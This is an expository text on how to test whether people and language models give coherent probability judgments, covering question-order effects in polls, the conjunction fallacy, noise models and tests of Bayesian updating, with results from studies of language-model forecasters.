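People's answers also depend on the order of the questions when the earlier question tells them nothing new. In September 1997 the pollster Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Vice President Al Gore. Half were asked about Clinton first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, report that 50% said yes about Clinton when he came first and 57% when he came after Gore. Gore's share was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came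 second. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when each came first, but only 3 points when each came second.

Moreira and de Barros (2021) give the full pattern of answers in *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates*. The shares they report are somewhat higher, apparently because they count only people who said yes or no to both questions.

| Answers | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first | Difference |
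|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.490 | 0.563 | +0.073 |
| No to both | 0.289 | 0.213 | −0.076 |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 0.045 | 0.026 | −0.019 |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 0.177 | 0.199 | +0.022 |

*Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* describes a December 2008 poll in which 88% of people who had just been asked about George W. Bush's performance as president said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the United States, compared with 78% of those who had not. An earlier question can therefore shift a group's answers by nearly ten points. But the poll doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves, because the two groups were made up of different people, and they gave yes/no answers instead of probabilities.

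The order of questions doesn't always affect the answers. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel two questions on political solidarity, one about Germany and one about Europe, and found no effect of order.

### A regularity in the polls, and the dispute about it

In the table, the share of people who gave the same answer about both men is 0.490 + 0.289 = 0.779 in one order and 0.563 + 0.213 = 0.776 in the other. The order of the questions changed which answers people gave but hardly changed how often their two answers matched. Wang and Busemeyer had predicted this from a model that uses mathematics from quantum physics.

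The model represents a person's beliefs as an arrow of length 1. One pair of perpendicular axes stands for yes and no about Clinton, and another pair, at an angle to the first, stands for yes and no about Gore. The probability of an answer is the square of the arrow's length along that answer's axis, and giving the answer turns the arrow onto that axis. In Wang and Busemeyer's illustration, the two pairs are 45° apart, and the probability of a yes to the first question is 0.70 if it is about Clinton and 0.96 if it is about Gore. After the first answer, the arrow lies at 45° to both axes of the other question, so the second answer is yes with probability 0.5. The probability that the two answers match depends only on the angle between the pairs of axes, so it is the same whichever question comes first. Wang and Busemeyer prove that order also makes no difference to this probability when the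 model has more dimensions.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested the prediction on 70 national surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 participants, and two laboratory studies. The surveys included all 66 Pew Research Center surveys from the previous decade that had varied the order of two questions, so these were not picked for showing an effect. If order never mattered, differences as large as those in the Pew surveys would occur by chance about four times in 10,000. The departures from the predicted equality were no larger than chance would often produce (p = 0.46). The equality also held closely in the 17 studies with the largest order effects, which matters because it holds almost automatically when order effects are tiny. Costello and Watts reproduce the main results in *Invariants in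 probabilistic reasoning*.

Several critics accept the regularity but reject the quantum explanation. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* shows that ordinary probability models in which people sometimes repeat their first choice can produce the same equality and fit the surveys about as well as the quantum model. A very simple version, in which a third of people repeat their first answer whatever the second question is and the rest answer as if order didn't matter, almost reproduces the Gallup table. Those who repeat always give matching answers, and the others match equally often in both orders, so the total share of matching answers can't change. Gore's share should fall from 0.76 to 0.69 when he comes second, and Clinton's should rise from 0.53 to 0.61 when he does; the table gives 0.67 and 0.59. This version can't explain polls in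 which an earlier question drives the answers further apart, so the full set of surveys needs a more flexible model.

Costello and Watts propose that people judge how likely something is by sampling their memories, and that memories that supported a yes to one question are more likely to be sampled again for the next. Their account also implies the equality, and it predicts that an earlier question will raise the yes answers to a later one if the two tend to be true together. The quantum model doesn't predict the direction of the shift. Across the surveys, the predicted and actual shifts correlated at 0.41, and at 0.71 in the 17 surveys with the largest effects. But the account predicts only half of the most famous case correctly. About 92% of the people who said yes to Clinton went on to say yes to Gore, so asking about Clinton first should have raised Gore's share, but it fell.

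The explanation most favourable to the respondent comes from Moreira and de Barros, who treat answering a question as a small experiment on oneself. Suppose someone gives 0.4 to Clinton's being honest, 0.7 to Gore's and 0.38 to both. In their model, thinking about Clinton makes the person weight "yes" by 0.4 and "no" by 0.6, the strengths of their own leanings. The probability for Gore becomes

(0.4 × 0.38 + 0.6 × 0.32) / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.66

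Here 0.32 is the probability that Gore is honest and Clinton isn't. Bayes' rule has lowered the probability that Gore is honest from 0.7 to 0.66. The model's weakness is that it counts the same opinion twice. The person's probability that Clinton is honest falls from 0.4 to 0.31 although they have learned nothing about him, which wouldn't happen with a Bayesian whose probabilities were settled. The model also doesn't fit the poll well. With the shares in the table, it raises Gore's probability very slightly, to 0.77.

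The quantum model has trouble explaining how people answer repeated questions. People asked A, then B, then A again typically repeat their first answer to A, according to *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory*. In the model, answering B moves the arrow, so the second answer to A could easily differ. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* concludes that conventional quantum theory can't account for both order effects and this kind of repetition. A later experiment by Busemeyer and Wang found that people don't always repeat their answers, so this objection is not decisive.

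An examiner cannot use the regularity to test whether someone is a Bayesian, because a group whose answers never depended on order would satisfy it perfectly, and the people in these surveys also satisfied it even though their answers did depend on order.

### Ways of asking, and what they cost

The safest method is to show the respondent every question first, ask for all the answers together and allow changes until the end. No question then gives the respondent new information while they answer, so a contradiction in the final answers is a certain refutation. The drawback is that the respondent sees "Strigli wins" next to "Strigli wins and it rains" and may correct a mistake that they would have made in ordinary life. Passing shows only that they can keep a list consistent while looking at it. Showing the list first but collecting the answers one by one makes the answers a little harder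 to compare, but respondents can then forget an answer or reconsider it halfway through.

The examiner also has to fix the questions in advance, which rules out the fast searches that choose each question based on earlier answers. A compromise is to search first, then show the respondent the few answers that conflict and ask whether they hold all of them now.

Asking again at the end is easier but less reliable, because people tend to repeat themselves. Someone who said 0.5 for a Strigli win may say 0.5 again from memory, or to avoid looking indecisive, even though their opinion has changed. Telling respondents that changes are welcome helps, but they may take it as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

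Randomising the question order helps with groups, because no question always follows the same one. Costello and Watts point out that when the order varies at random, the influence of one question on the next becomes another source of random noise. In their model, this noise pulls average estimates towards 50%, so averaging over many people doesn't fully cancel it. A single respondent still hears the questions in one order, and any effect of that order remains in their answers.

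An examiner can also announce how the questions are chosen. If a die picks them from a published list, the respondent learns nothing about Strigli from hearing that Strigli came up. The respondent also learns nothing from the choice if a published rule picks each question using only their earlier answers, which they already know. However, a respondent who knows the rule can prepare for it, and one who distrusts the examiner may not believe the announcement. The examiner should also avoid adding facts between questions. A Gallup poll about the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson broke the regularity. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) relays Wang and Busemeyer's explanation that the interviewers had given background information about each man before asking about him.

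If the respondent is a program that keeps no memory between sessions, the examiner can ask each question in a new session, so that no earlier question affects the answer. But the question itself can still be evidence. Being asked about a win and rain together may lead the program to raise the probability of both, while being asked about only one of them does not, so a Bayesian could still report 0.5 for a win, 0.5 for rain and 0.6 for both. The examiner can deal with this by including the full list of questions, or the rule for choosing them, in every session. A program may also give different answers to the same question on different runs, so each question needs several sessions. The examiner can also ask the same program the questions in both orders from the same starting point, which is impossible with a person.

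## Measuring incoherence in people and language models

Almost anyone who answers enough connected questions will break a law of probability. A person who rounds to the nearest 5% will give probabilities that miss the correct total by a few points, and a language model may answer 0.62 on one run and 0.60 on the next. By de Finetti's theorem, these small errors allow a bet that is sure to lose, just as giving "Strigli wins and it rains" twice the probability of "Strigli wins" does. The examiner therefore has to measure how large a contradiction is and check whether something other than incoherent beliefs could have produced it.

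### Rounding and the size of a contradiction

The guaranteed profit that Andrews and Sarkar calculate is a convenient measure of incoherence because it equals the smallest adjustment that would make the reports coherent. Rounding coherent beliefs can't produce a profit of more than half the rounding step. For example, someone who rounds to the nearest 0.1 moves each belief by at most 0.05, so the reports are within 0.05 of a coherent set.

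Suppose a respondent who answers in tenths reports 0.3 for "Strigli wins", 0.4 for "the match is a tie" and 0.8 for "one or the other". The last number should be the sum of the first two, 0.7. The smallest adjustment that makes the reports coherent raises the first two by 0.033 each and lowers the third by 0.033. Rounding to tenths can change a number by up to 0.05, so it could explain the whole discrepancy. Beliefs of 0.34, 0.44 and 0.78 are coherent and round to exactly these reports. If the third report were 0.9, each number would have to move by 0.067, and no coherent beliefs would round to the three reports. Rounding also can't explain the original reports if the respondent normally answers in steps of 0.05, because it then changes each number by at most 0.025.

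The respondent who gave 0.33 to each of three teams passes this test, because each report needs to rise by only 0.0033 to make the total 1, and rounding to two decimal places allows 0.005. The language model that gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two halves of a range and 0.8167 to the whole range fails it. Andrews and Sarkar told the model to give four decimal places, so rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005 per dollar staked. The actual profit was about 0.011 per dollar, more than 200 times as much.

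People seldom say what they round to, but their answers usually show it. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) report that about 55% of their participants' answers on a scale from 0 to 100 were rounded to the nearest 5.

A gap of a given size can matter more near 0 or 1 than in the middle. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a measure that allows for this. They imagine a bookmaker who starts from the respondent's reports and changes the prices as the examiner bets, according to a logarithmic rule. If the respondent gives *p* to a claim and *q* to its negation, the largest profit the examiner can guarantee is

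−2 ln( √(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*) )

Paleka and colleagues' measure gives a profit of 0.010 when someone reports 0.5 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation, and 0.057 when the reports are 0.89 and 0.01. Each pair's sum is 0.1 away from 1, and Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 for both. But someone who gives 0.89 to a claim should give 0.11 to its negation, and treating a one-in-nine chance as one in a hundred is a more serious mistake than saying 0.6 instead of 0.5. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01, so the first pair barely fails.

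### How incoherent language models are

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. They ran ten checks, each on sets of two to four related questions about public events, and asked each question separately. They gave most models 500 sets per check. On questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, failed on 58% of the sets that paired a claim with its negation and 27% of the sets in which one claim implied another.

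It also failed 56% of the checks in which the second question only reworded the first. This makes the negation result harder to interpret, because a model whose answers change that much with wording would often fail the negation check even if negation itself caused no errors.

Checks on small sets can also miss contradictions. The respondent who gives 0.1 to each of nine teams would pass any test that compared only four of those reports at a time. Someone who answers 50% to everything would pass seven of the ten checks, including the ones for negation and paraphrase. Paleka and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o-mini more coherent by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers to fit together. The adjusted answers did better on the checks used to adjust them, but they did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate.

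In their September 2026 study, Andrews and Sarkar looked for every contradiction that the answers to a fixed set of questions can contain. They chose two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 cases. In each case, they showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and asked it the fourteen questions about the next day's return, each in a separate session. They tested fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

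GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most coherent. Someone betting against it could guarantee an average profit of 0.0021 per dollar staked. The guaranteed profit was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in six. Against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, it averaged 0.1994. In a typical case, at least one of that model's fourteen reports would have to change by about 20 percentage points for them all to fit a single probability distribution.

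The models differed by a factor of nearly 100 in coherence but much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores (the average squared gap between a report and the truth, 1 or 0) ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The range may be narrow partly because nobody can predict a stock's next daily return very well. Ranking the models by coherence and by accuracy still gave very similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, which would affect their accuracy scores.

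In Paleka and colleagues' data, the link between consistency and accuracy depended on the check. For a check involving conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For negation, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. Better models may be both more consistent and more accurate, so even a strong correlation doesn't show that a particular coherent answer is accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

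### Which questions and prompts bring it out

Andrews and Sarkar ran their further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B alone. One compared sets of eight questions about two stocks, with four questions about the first stock's return and four about both returns together. In the "linked" sets, the four joint questions divided a single event into all its parts. For example, the event might be the first stock falling sharply, and each question would pair it with one of four possible outcomes for the second. Coherent reports on the parts would add up to the report on the whole event. In the other sets, the joint questions belonged to different events, so this constraint didn't apply. The guaranteed profit was 0.00097 higher on average for the linked sets than for the others. In a similar comparison using two days instead of two stocks, it was 0.0021 higher.

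These differences are large for a model whose profit on the basic questions was 0.0021. An examiner can use them to choose which questions to ask, but they don't show that the model reasons worse about linked events, because an existing contradiction can appear in one more place in a linked set.

Andrews and Sarkar also added a short note, unrelated to the stock, from the person requesting the forecast. Most versions of the note, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way", made the answers significantly less coherent. The largest increases in incoherence came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. Some notes raised incoherence roughly tenfold.

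A hint can make the answers contradict one another, rather than move them all to a new coherent set, because the model answered each question in a separate session with the same hint every time. If the hint moved every report a tenth of the way towards 0.7, a claim at 0.4 would rise to 0.43 and its negation would rise from 0.6 to 0.61, for a total of 1.04 instead of 1.

Relevant information didn't always make the model's answers more coherent either. Telling it how often the stock's past returns had fallen in each range helped, but showing it a recent headline about the company made its answers much less coherent. When the model saw all fourteen questions in one prompt instead of in separate sessions, its incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would produce.

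### Linda and the conjunction fallacy

The best-known evidence of incoherence in people comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a 31-year-old, outspoken and very bright philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice as a student. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

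Preferring "A and B" to A in this way is called the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman looked for it in many other forms.

| Problem | Respondents | Share committing the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: which is more probable? | 142 students | 85% |
| Linda: rate each from 1 to 9 | 119 students | 82% |
| Linda: the same, with "bank teller whether or not" she is a feminist | 75 students | 57% |
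| Linda: which would you bet on to win $10? | 60 students | 56% |
| Linda: rate each from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken statistics | 36% |
| Rank a patient's likely symptoms | Practising physicians | 91% |
| What percentage of men have had a heart attack? And are over 55 and have had one? | 147 students | 65% |
| The same, as numbers out of 100 men | 117 students | 25% |
| The same, after also estimating how many are over 55 | 360 students | 11% |

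Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to *representativeness*, the tendency to judge probability by how well a description fits a stereotype. Linda resembles a feminist much more than a bank teller, so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" improves the fit. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called Linda only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule.

The table doesn't show how often people contradict themselves in general, because Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to produce errors. Most of the Linda respondents also chose or ranked statements instead of giving probabilities. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) cites studies in which asking for numerical estimates reduced the error rate by about 30 percentage points. The heart attack questions are closer to the examiner's game, because respondents had to give a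 number for each claim.

### Whether people misread the question

Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that many people who "fail" the Linda problem have interpreted it sensibly. If "probable" meant only mathematical probability, people wouldn't need to read about Linda's character. They expect a speaker to say relevant things, so they look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description matter, such as "plausible" or "a credible story".

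To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to explain the word "probability" to somebody with limited German. Fifteen of the 18 committed the fallacy. Only seven of the group's 39 paraphrases were mathematical. In another experiment, some students rated how typical Linda was of each group before answering the question about probability, which gave the description a purpose. Their error rate was 59%, compared with 88% for students asked about probability straight away. Among students who thought aloud while answering, the error rate was 27% with the typicality rating and 82% without it. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 20 students how many of 200 women like Linda fell into each group, nobody committed the fallacy.

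Readers might also misread the shorter statement, taking "bank teller", next to "bank teller and feminist", to mean "bank teller but not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of their physicians whether they had assumed that the patient had only the one symptom, and 60 said they had not. In a problem about the tennis player Björn Borg, 72% of respondents thought it more likely that he would lose the first set and win the match than that he would lose the first set. Another group saw possible set-by-set results and marked which of the statements each result would make true. With very few exceptions, they counted the statement that Borg would lose the first set as true whenever he lost it, whether or not he won the match.

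The examiner can also show the two statements to different people. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group typically gave a probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A second group typically gave a probability of 0.47% to both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The LessWrong post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that nobody could have read the first statement as "suspension but no invasion", because each group saw only one statement. But like the split polls on question order, this method cannot show that any individual is incoherent.

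Misreading probably accounts for much of the 85%. It doesn't explain the results with bets, where probability wasn't mentioned, or the students who gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had heart attacks than for men who had had heart attacks. Costello and Watts report that the fallacy still occurred at rates of 10% to 50% in experiments designed to exclude misunderstandings.

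### Noise added to coherent beliefs

Costello and Watts think that the remaining errors come from random mistakes in recall. Suppose someone judges how often it rains by going through remembered days and counting the wet ones, but misreads each memory with probability *d*, taking a wet day for a dry one or the reverse. If the correct share is P, the average estimate is

(1 − *d*) × P + *d* × (1 − P) = (1 − 2*d*) × P + *d*

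With *d* = 0.1, a share of 0 becomes 0.1 on average, 0.5 stays at 0.5, and 0.9 becomes 0.82. Random mistakes pull estimates towards the middle because a number near 0 can rise much further than it can fall. The blog post *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) illustrates this with a YouGov survey in which Americans guessed, on average, that 30% of American adults live in New York City, when the true figure is 3%. If half of the people knew the right answer and the other half picked a random number between 0 and 100, the average guess would already be 26.5%.

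Noise can also produce the conjunction fallacy. Suppose someone believes with probability 0.40 that Strigli will win, and with probability 0.38 that it will rain and Strigli will win. If each report varies by a few points, they will often report the conjunction as more probable than the win alone. This should happen at most half the time, because their underlying probability for the conjunction is never the higher of the two.

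The theory is testable because the pull towards the middle should cancel in some combinations of answers and not in others. Suppose a respondent's underlying beliefs are 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.5 for both and 0.8 for either, with *d* = 0.1. The average reports are then 0.66, 0.58, 0.50 and 0.74. The first two add up to 1.24, and so do the last two, as coherence requires. Coherence also requires the reports for A and "B without A" to add up to the report for "either". But "B without A" has an underlying probability of 0.1 and an average report of 0.18, so the sum is 0.84 rather than 0.74. The difference of 0.1 is exactly *d*. In general, when coherence requires a combination of reports to equal zero, each added report contributes one *d* to the average result and each subtracted report removes one.

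Costello and Watts asked people for the probabilities of weather events such as "cold", "cold and windy" and "cold or windy" on a random day in Ireland. Each combination of probabilities in the table would be 0 for a coherent respondent.

| Combination | Noise model | Average in people |
|---|---|---|
| A + B − both − either | 0 | 0.007 (83 people); −0.039 (66 people) |
| A + (B without A) − B − (A without B) | 0 | 0.038 |
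| A + (B without A) − either | *d* | 0.254 |
| (A without B) + both − A | *d* | 0.265 |
| (A without B) + (B without A) + both − either | 2*d* | 0.487 |
| (A without B) + (B without A) + 2 × both − A − B | 2*d* | 0.527 |

The results fit the pattern well, with *d* at about 0.25. The same people committed the conjunction fallacy in nearly half of all cases, and those with a higher estimated *d* committed it more often (a correlation of 0.57). In the experiment with 66 people, however, the averages are not as close to zero as Costello and Watts suggest. They report a combined average of −0.0001 for the first two rows, but only because one combination is 0.04 above zero and the other is 0.04 below.

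Simply answering 0.5 to every question would also produce this pattern, with scores of 0 on the first two combinations, 0.5 on the next two and 1 on the last two. The proportions alone therefore can't show that the answers come from coherent beliefs. The participants did vary their answers, but any habit that pulled those answers towards 0.5 would produce a similar pattern.

Tversky and Kahneman had considered and rejected the idea that people are coherent underneath their random errors. They suspected that incoherence was "more than skin deep". The error rates they found, 85% and 91%, are well above the noise model's maximum of 50%. Costello and Watts reply that misunderstandings inflated these rates, and that the maximum no longer applies if people make more mistakes about some kinds of event than others. But noise alone doesn't explain why Linda's description matters so much. The model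 fits ordinary questions about the weather better than questions that come with a misleading story.

### The same sums in language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested these combinations on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. All four models deviated more on combinations with more added than subtracted reports, as people do. The larger model in each family deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

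They prefer a different explanation, called the Bayesian Sampler. On this account, a respondent draws a few samples from memory and combines them with a prior that favours middling probabilities. For example, someone who recalls eight days might add one imaginary wet day and one imaginary dry day before working out the share. The average report is then

(8 × P + 1) / 10 = 0.8 × P + 0.1

This is the noise model's formula with *d* = 0.1, so the two theories predict the same averages. They differ in whether they count the pull towards the middle as a mistake. A person who remembers eight dry days would be foolish to conclude that it never rains, so some caution is reasonable. A respondent could answer each question in a sensible Bayesian way and still give incoherent reports, because the caution applies to each question separately.

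Zhu and Griffiths also asked the models each question five times. The models' answers, like people's, varied most near 0.5 and least near 0 or 1, as the Bayesian Sampler predicts. Costello and Watts's version of the noise model predicts the same variation at every probability. But a version in which people count only a sample of their memories also predicts more variation near 0.5, and Zhu and Griffiths accept that the models' answers don't show which account is right.

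In Andrews and Sarkar's study, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical on all five runs, and averaging the runs made them only slightly more coherent. Random variation between runs was therefore not the main cause of that model's contradictions. A bias towards middling probabilities could still have contributed, since it would be the same on every run.

### Ruling out the innocent explanations

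An examiner who finds a contradiction larger than the rounding tolerance should ask the same questions again. Suppose a program answers the full list of questions in each of ten separate sessions, and its answers average 0.40 for "Strigli wins" and 0.47 for "Strigli wins and it rains". Each average has a standard error of 0.01, meaning that it would typically shift by about that much if the examiner repeated all ten sessions. The standard error of the difference is √(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.014, so the gap of 0.07 is about five standard errors, and chance variation is a very poor explanation for it.

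Averaging repeated reports removes the random scatter but not the pull towards 0.5, so the examiner should prefer tests whose results the pull doesn't change. Under the noise model, the average reports for a claim and its negation should still add up to 1, and the averages for A and B should still have the same total as the averages for "both" and "at least one". The conjunction test also works, because the pull never reverses the order of two averages. But if the average reports for three teams, only one of which can win, add up to 1.1, the pull may be responsible.

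People tend to repeat their earlier answers, so the examiner can wait a few days or ask other questions before repeating one. But a longer wait gives the respondent more time to learn something new and change their mind for good reasons.

The examiner can reword the questions to help with misreading. They might ask for the probability that "Strigli wins, whether or not it rains", or ask in how many of 100 such matches Strigli would win. If two wordings of one question get answers 0.08 apart, a gap of 0.07 between two different questions is weak evidence of incoherence. Suppose instead that the reworded questions get 0.41 and 0.46. The conjunction still gets the higher probability, and each answer has changed by only 0.01. The examiner can then ask which results would make each statement true, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the Borg problem. A respondent who says that a win in the rain doesn't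 count as "Strigli wins" has misread the question.

Careless respondents can often be identified from their answers. Costello and Watts excluded one participant who had answered 100 to all but four questions and another who had answered 0 to all but two. Including a few obvious tautologies in the list will identify others. Real stakes give people a reason to take the questions seriously, but they don't always change the answers. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if the sequence of die rolls they picked came up. One sequence was another with an extra roll added at the front, so it could not be more likely to come up than the shorter one. The longer sequence was chosen by 65% of those playing for money and 62% of those who only imagined playing.

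Finally, the examiner can show the respondent the contradiction. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people who misunderstood a question will say so, while people who made a real error will usually admit they should have known better. When they confronted 24 physicians with their answers, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. One student accepted that the rule was valid, then said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." None of these checks can expose a respondent who deliberately gives incoherent answers and then insists they are sincere.

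## Testing how a respondent updates on evidence it is shown

Conditionalisation requires that when a respondent learns evidence E, their new probability of a claim H equals their old probability of H given E. A respondent who breaks this rule isn't a Bayesian, even if their reports are coherent both before and after they learn E. To test this, the examiner needs to collect some reports, show the respondent E, and then collect at least one more report.

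### Three questions and a test result

Suppose a patient is waiting for the result of a medical test. The examiner asks the respondent how likely the result is to be positive, and how likely it is that the patient both has the disease and will test positive. Then the examiner shows the respondent a positive result and asks how likely the patient is to have the disease.

If the first two answers were 0.38 and 0.24, the third must be 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. These numbers match the earlier example of Bayes' rule, but here the respondent supplies them, so the examiner doesn't need to know how common the disease is or how often the test errs.

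Sometimes fewer answers are enough. A Bayesian who gave "positive and sick" a probability of 0.24 before the test must give "sick" at least 0.24 after a positive result, whatever they thought of the test, because the probability of a positive result can't exceed 1. Someone who has seen the positive result and trusts what they saw fails with a single answer if they give "the result was positive" a probability below 1.

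If the result is negative, the examiner also needs the respondent's original probability for the disease. If that was 0.3, then "negative and sick" had probability 0.06 and "negative" had 0.62, so the new report should be 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10. An examiner who can't tell which result is coming should get all three reports first. *BASIL* (2025), a method for testing language models, uses different questions for the same purpose. It asks for the prior, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and the posterior, then compares that posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives.

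Rounding can affect this test more than one that only adds reports, because the examiner divides one report by another. If the respondent rounds to two decimal places, reports of 0.38 for E and 0.24 for "H and E" are consistent with any third report from 0.61 to 0.65. If they round to the nearest 0.05 and report 0.40 and 0.25, the third report can be anything from 0.55 to 0.75. When the evidence is unlikely, rounding can make the test useless. Reports of 0.02 and 0.01, rounded to two places, are consistent with any third report from 0.20 to 1.

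The size of a mismatch is a clue to its cause. This is easiest to see with *odds*, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A prior of 0.3 means odds of 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43. A positive result is four times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one (0.8 against 0.2), so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four, to 1.71, which is a probability of 0.63. In the table, "half weight" means multiplying the odds by the square root of the correct factor, which here is two instead of four.

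| What the respondent does | Prior of 0.3 | Prior of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Ignores the prior | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ignores the result | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Gives the result half weight | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Gives the prior and the result half weight | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The two mistakes in the last row partly cancel when the prior is 0.3, so the answer could be mistaken for a rounded 0.63, but they push the answer in the same direction when the prior is 0.7. An examiner who suspects both mistakes can therefore detect them more easily with a case where the prior and the evidence point the same way.

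### When a mismatch proves nothing

The rule applies only if the respondent learned E and nothing else relevant. If the printed result also shows that the reading barely crossed the threshold, a report of 0.5 may be reasonable.

E must also have had a probability above 0. Someone who gave 0 to a positive result, and 0 to "positive and sick", leaves the examiner with 0 / 0, which puts no limit on the next report. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a more general form of conditionalisation, due to Rescorla, that covers evidence with a prior probability of 0.)

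A respondent can also break the rule of conditionalisation because she has forgotten something, even if her reasoning is sound. The same article describes a woman who is 99% sure she had spaghetti last night. She eats spaghetti about one day in ten, and in a year she will have forgotten this particular dinner, so she will then give it a probability of about 0.1. An examiner who asked her on both dates would see her report fall from 0.99 to 0.1, though she had received no evidence that she ate something else.

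Examiners most easily overlook the excuse that concerns how the evidence came to be revealed. In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors, and you choose door 1. The host knows where the prize is and always opens another door with no prize behind it. He opens door 3. How likely is it now that the prize is behind door 1?

Suppose the examiner had asked beforehand for the probability that the prize is not behind door 3 (2/3) and the probability that it is behind door 1 and not behind door 3 (1/3). The direct test would then require an answer of 1/2. But the right answer is 1/3, if the host picks at random when both of the other doors are empty. The respondent learned more than "the prize is not behind door 3". They learned that the host opened door 3, which he does half the time if the prize is behind door 1, always if it is behind door 2, and never if it is behind door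 3:

P(host opens door 3) = 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/2

P(door 1, given that he opens door 3) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/3

So a careless examiner would accept the wrong answer and fail the respondent who got it right. Other assumptions about the host give other answers. If he opened a door at random and happened to find no prize, door 1 has probability 1/2. If he knows where the prize is and opens door 2 whenever it is empty, then opening door 3 proves that the prize is behind door 2, and the probability of door 1 drops to 0.

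An examiner who chooses which facts to reveal is in the host's position. If someone runs five tests on a patient and shows you only the positive one, you have learned much less than if they had run only that test. The examiner can avoid this problem by promising in advance to reveal the result of one particular test, whatever it is, and by first asking about the disclosure itself ("how likely is the host to open door 3?").

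### Asking what each result would do

Another test needs no report about E at all. The examiner asks for the respondent's probability now, and for the probability they would hold after each possible result. By the laws of probability,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The present probability is therefore an average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each result is. In the disease example, 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 comes to 0.3 after rounding. An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so a respondent whose probability is 0.3 now but would rise to 0.4 after a positive result and to 0.35 after a negative one isn't a Bayesian. People do reason like this, as when someone might take a company's denial of a rumour as a sign that the rumour is true, though they would have taken its silence the same way.

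The respondent who answers 1/2 in the Monty Hall problem fails this test too. Their probability for door 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever door the host opens, so the examiner can buy a $1 ticket on door 1 from them for $0.33 and sell it back afterwards for $0.50. As the Stanford article explains, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow showed that when the things people might learn overlap, this can happen even if they faithfully conditionalise. "Not behind door 2" and "not behind door 3" overlap because both are true if the prize is behind door 1, whereas "the host opens door 2" and "the host opens door 3" can't both be true.

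The answers also determine how likely a Bayesian must think each result is. A Bayesian who reports 0.3 now, 0.6 after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one must give a positive result a probability of (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.4. The examiner can ask for that probability as a fourth question.

Asking about several claims at once makes the test stricter. Suppose a respondent gives probabilities of 1/3 each to a Strigli win, loss and tie. After good news from the training ground they would say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and after bad news 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Each 1/3 lies between its two later values, so no answer fails on its own. But good news would need a probability of 0.44 to fit the answers about a win, 0.67 for a loss and 0.33 for a tie. No single probability fits all three, so the answers together prove that the respondent is not a Bayesian.

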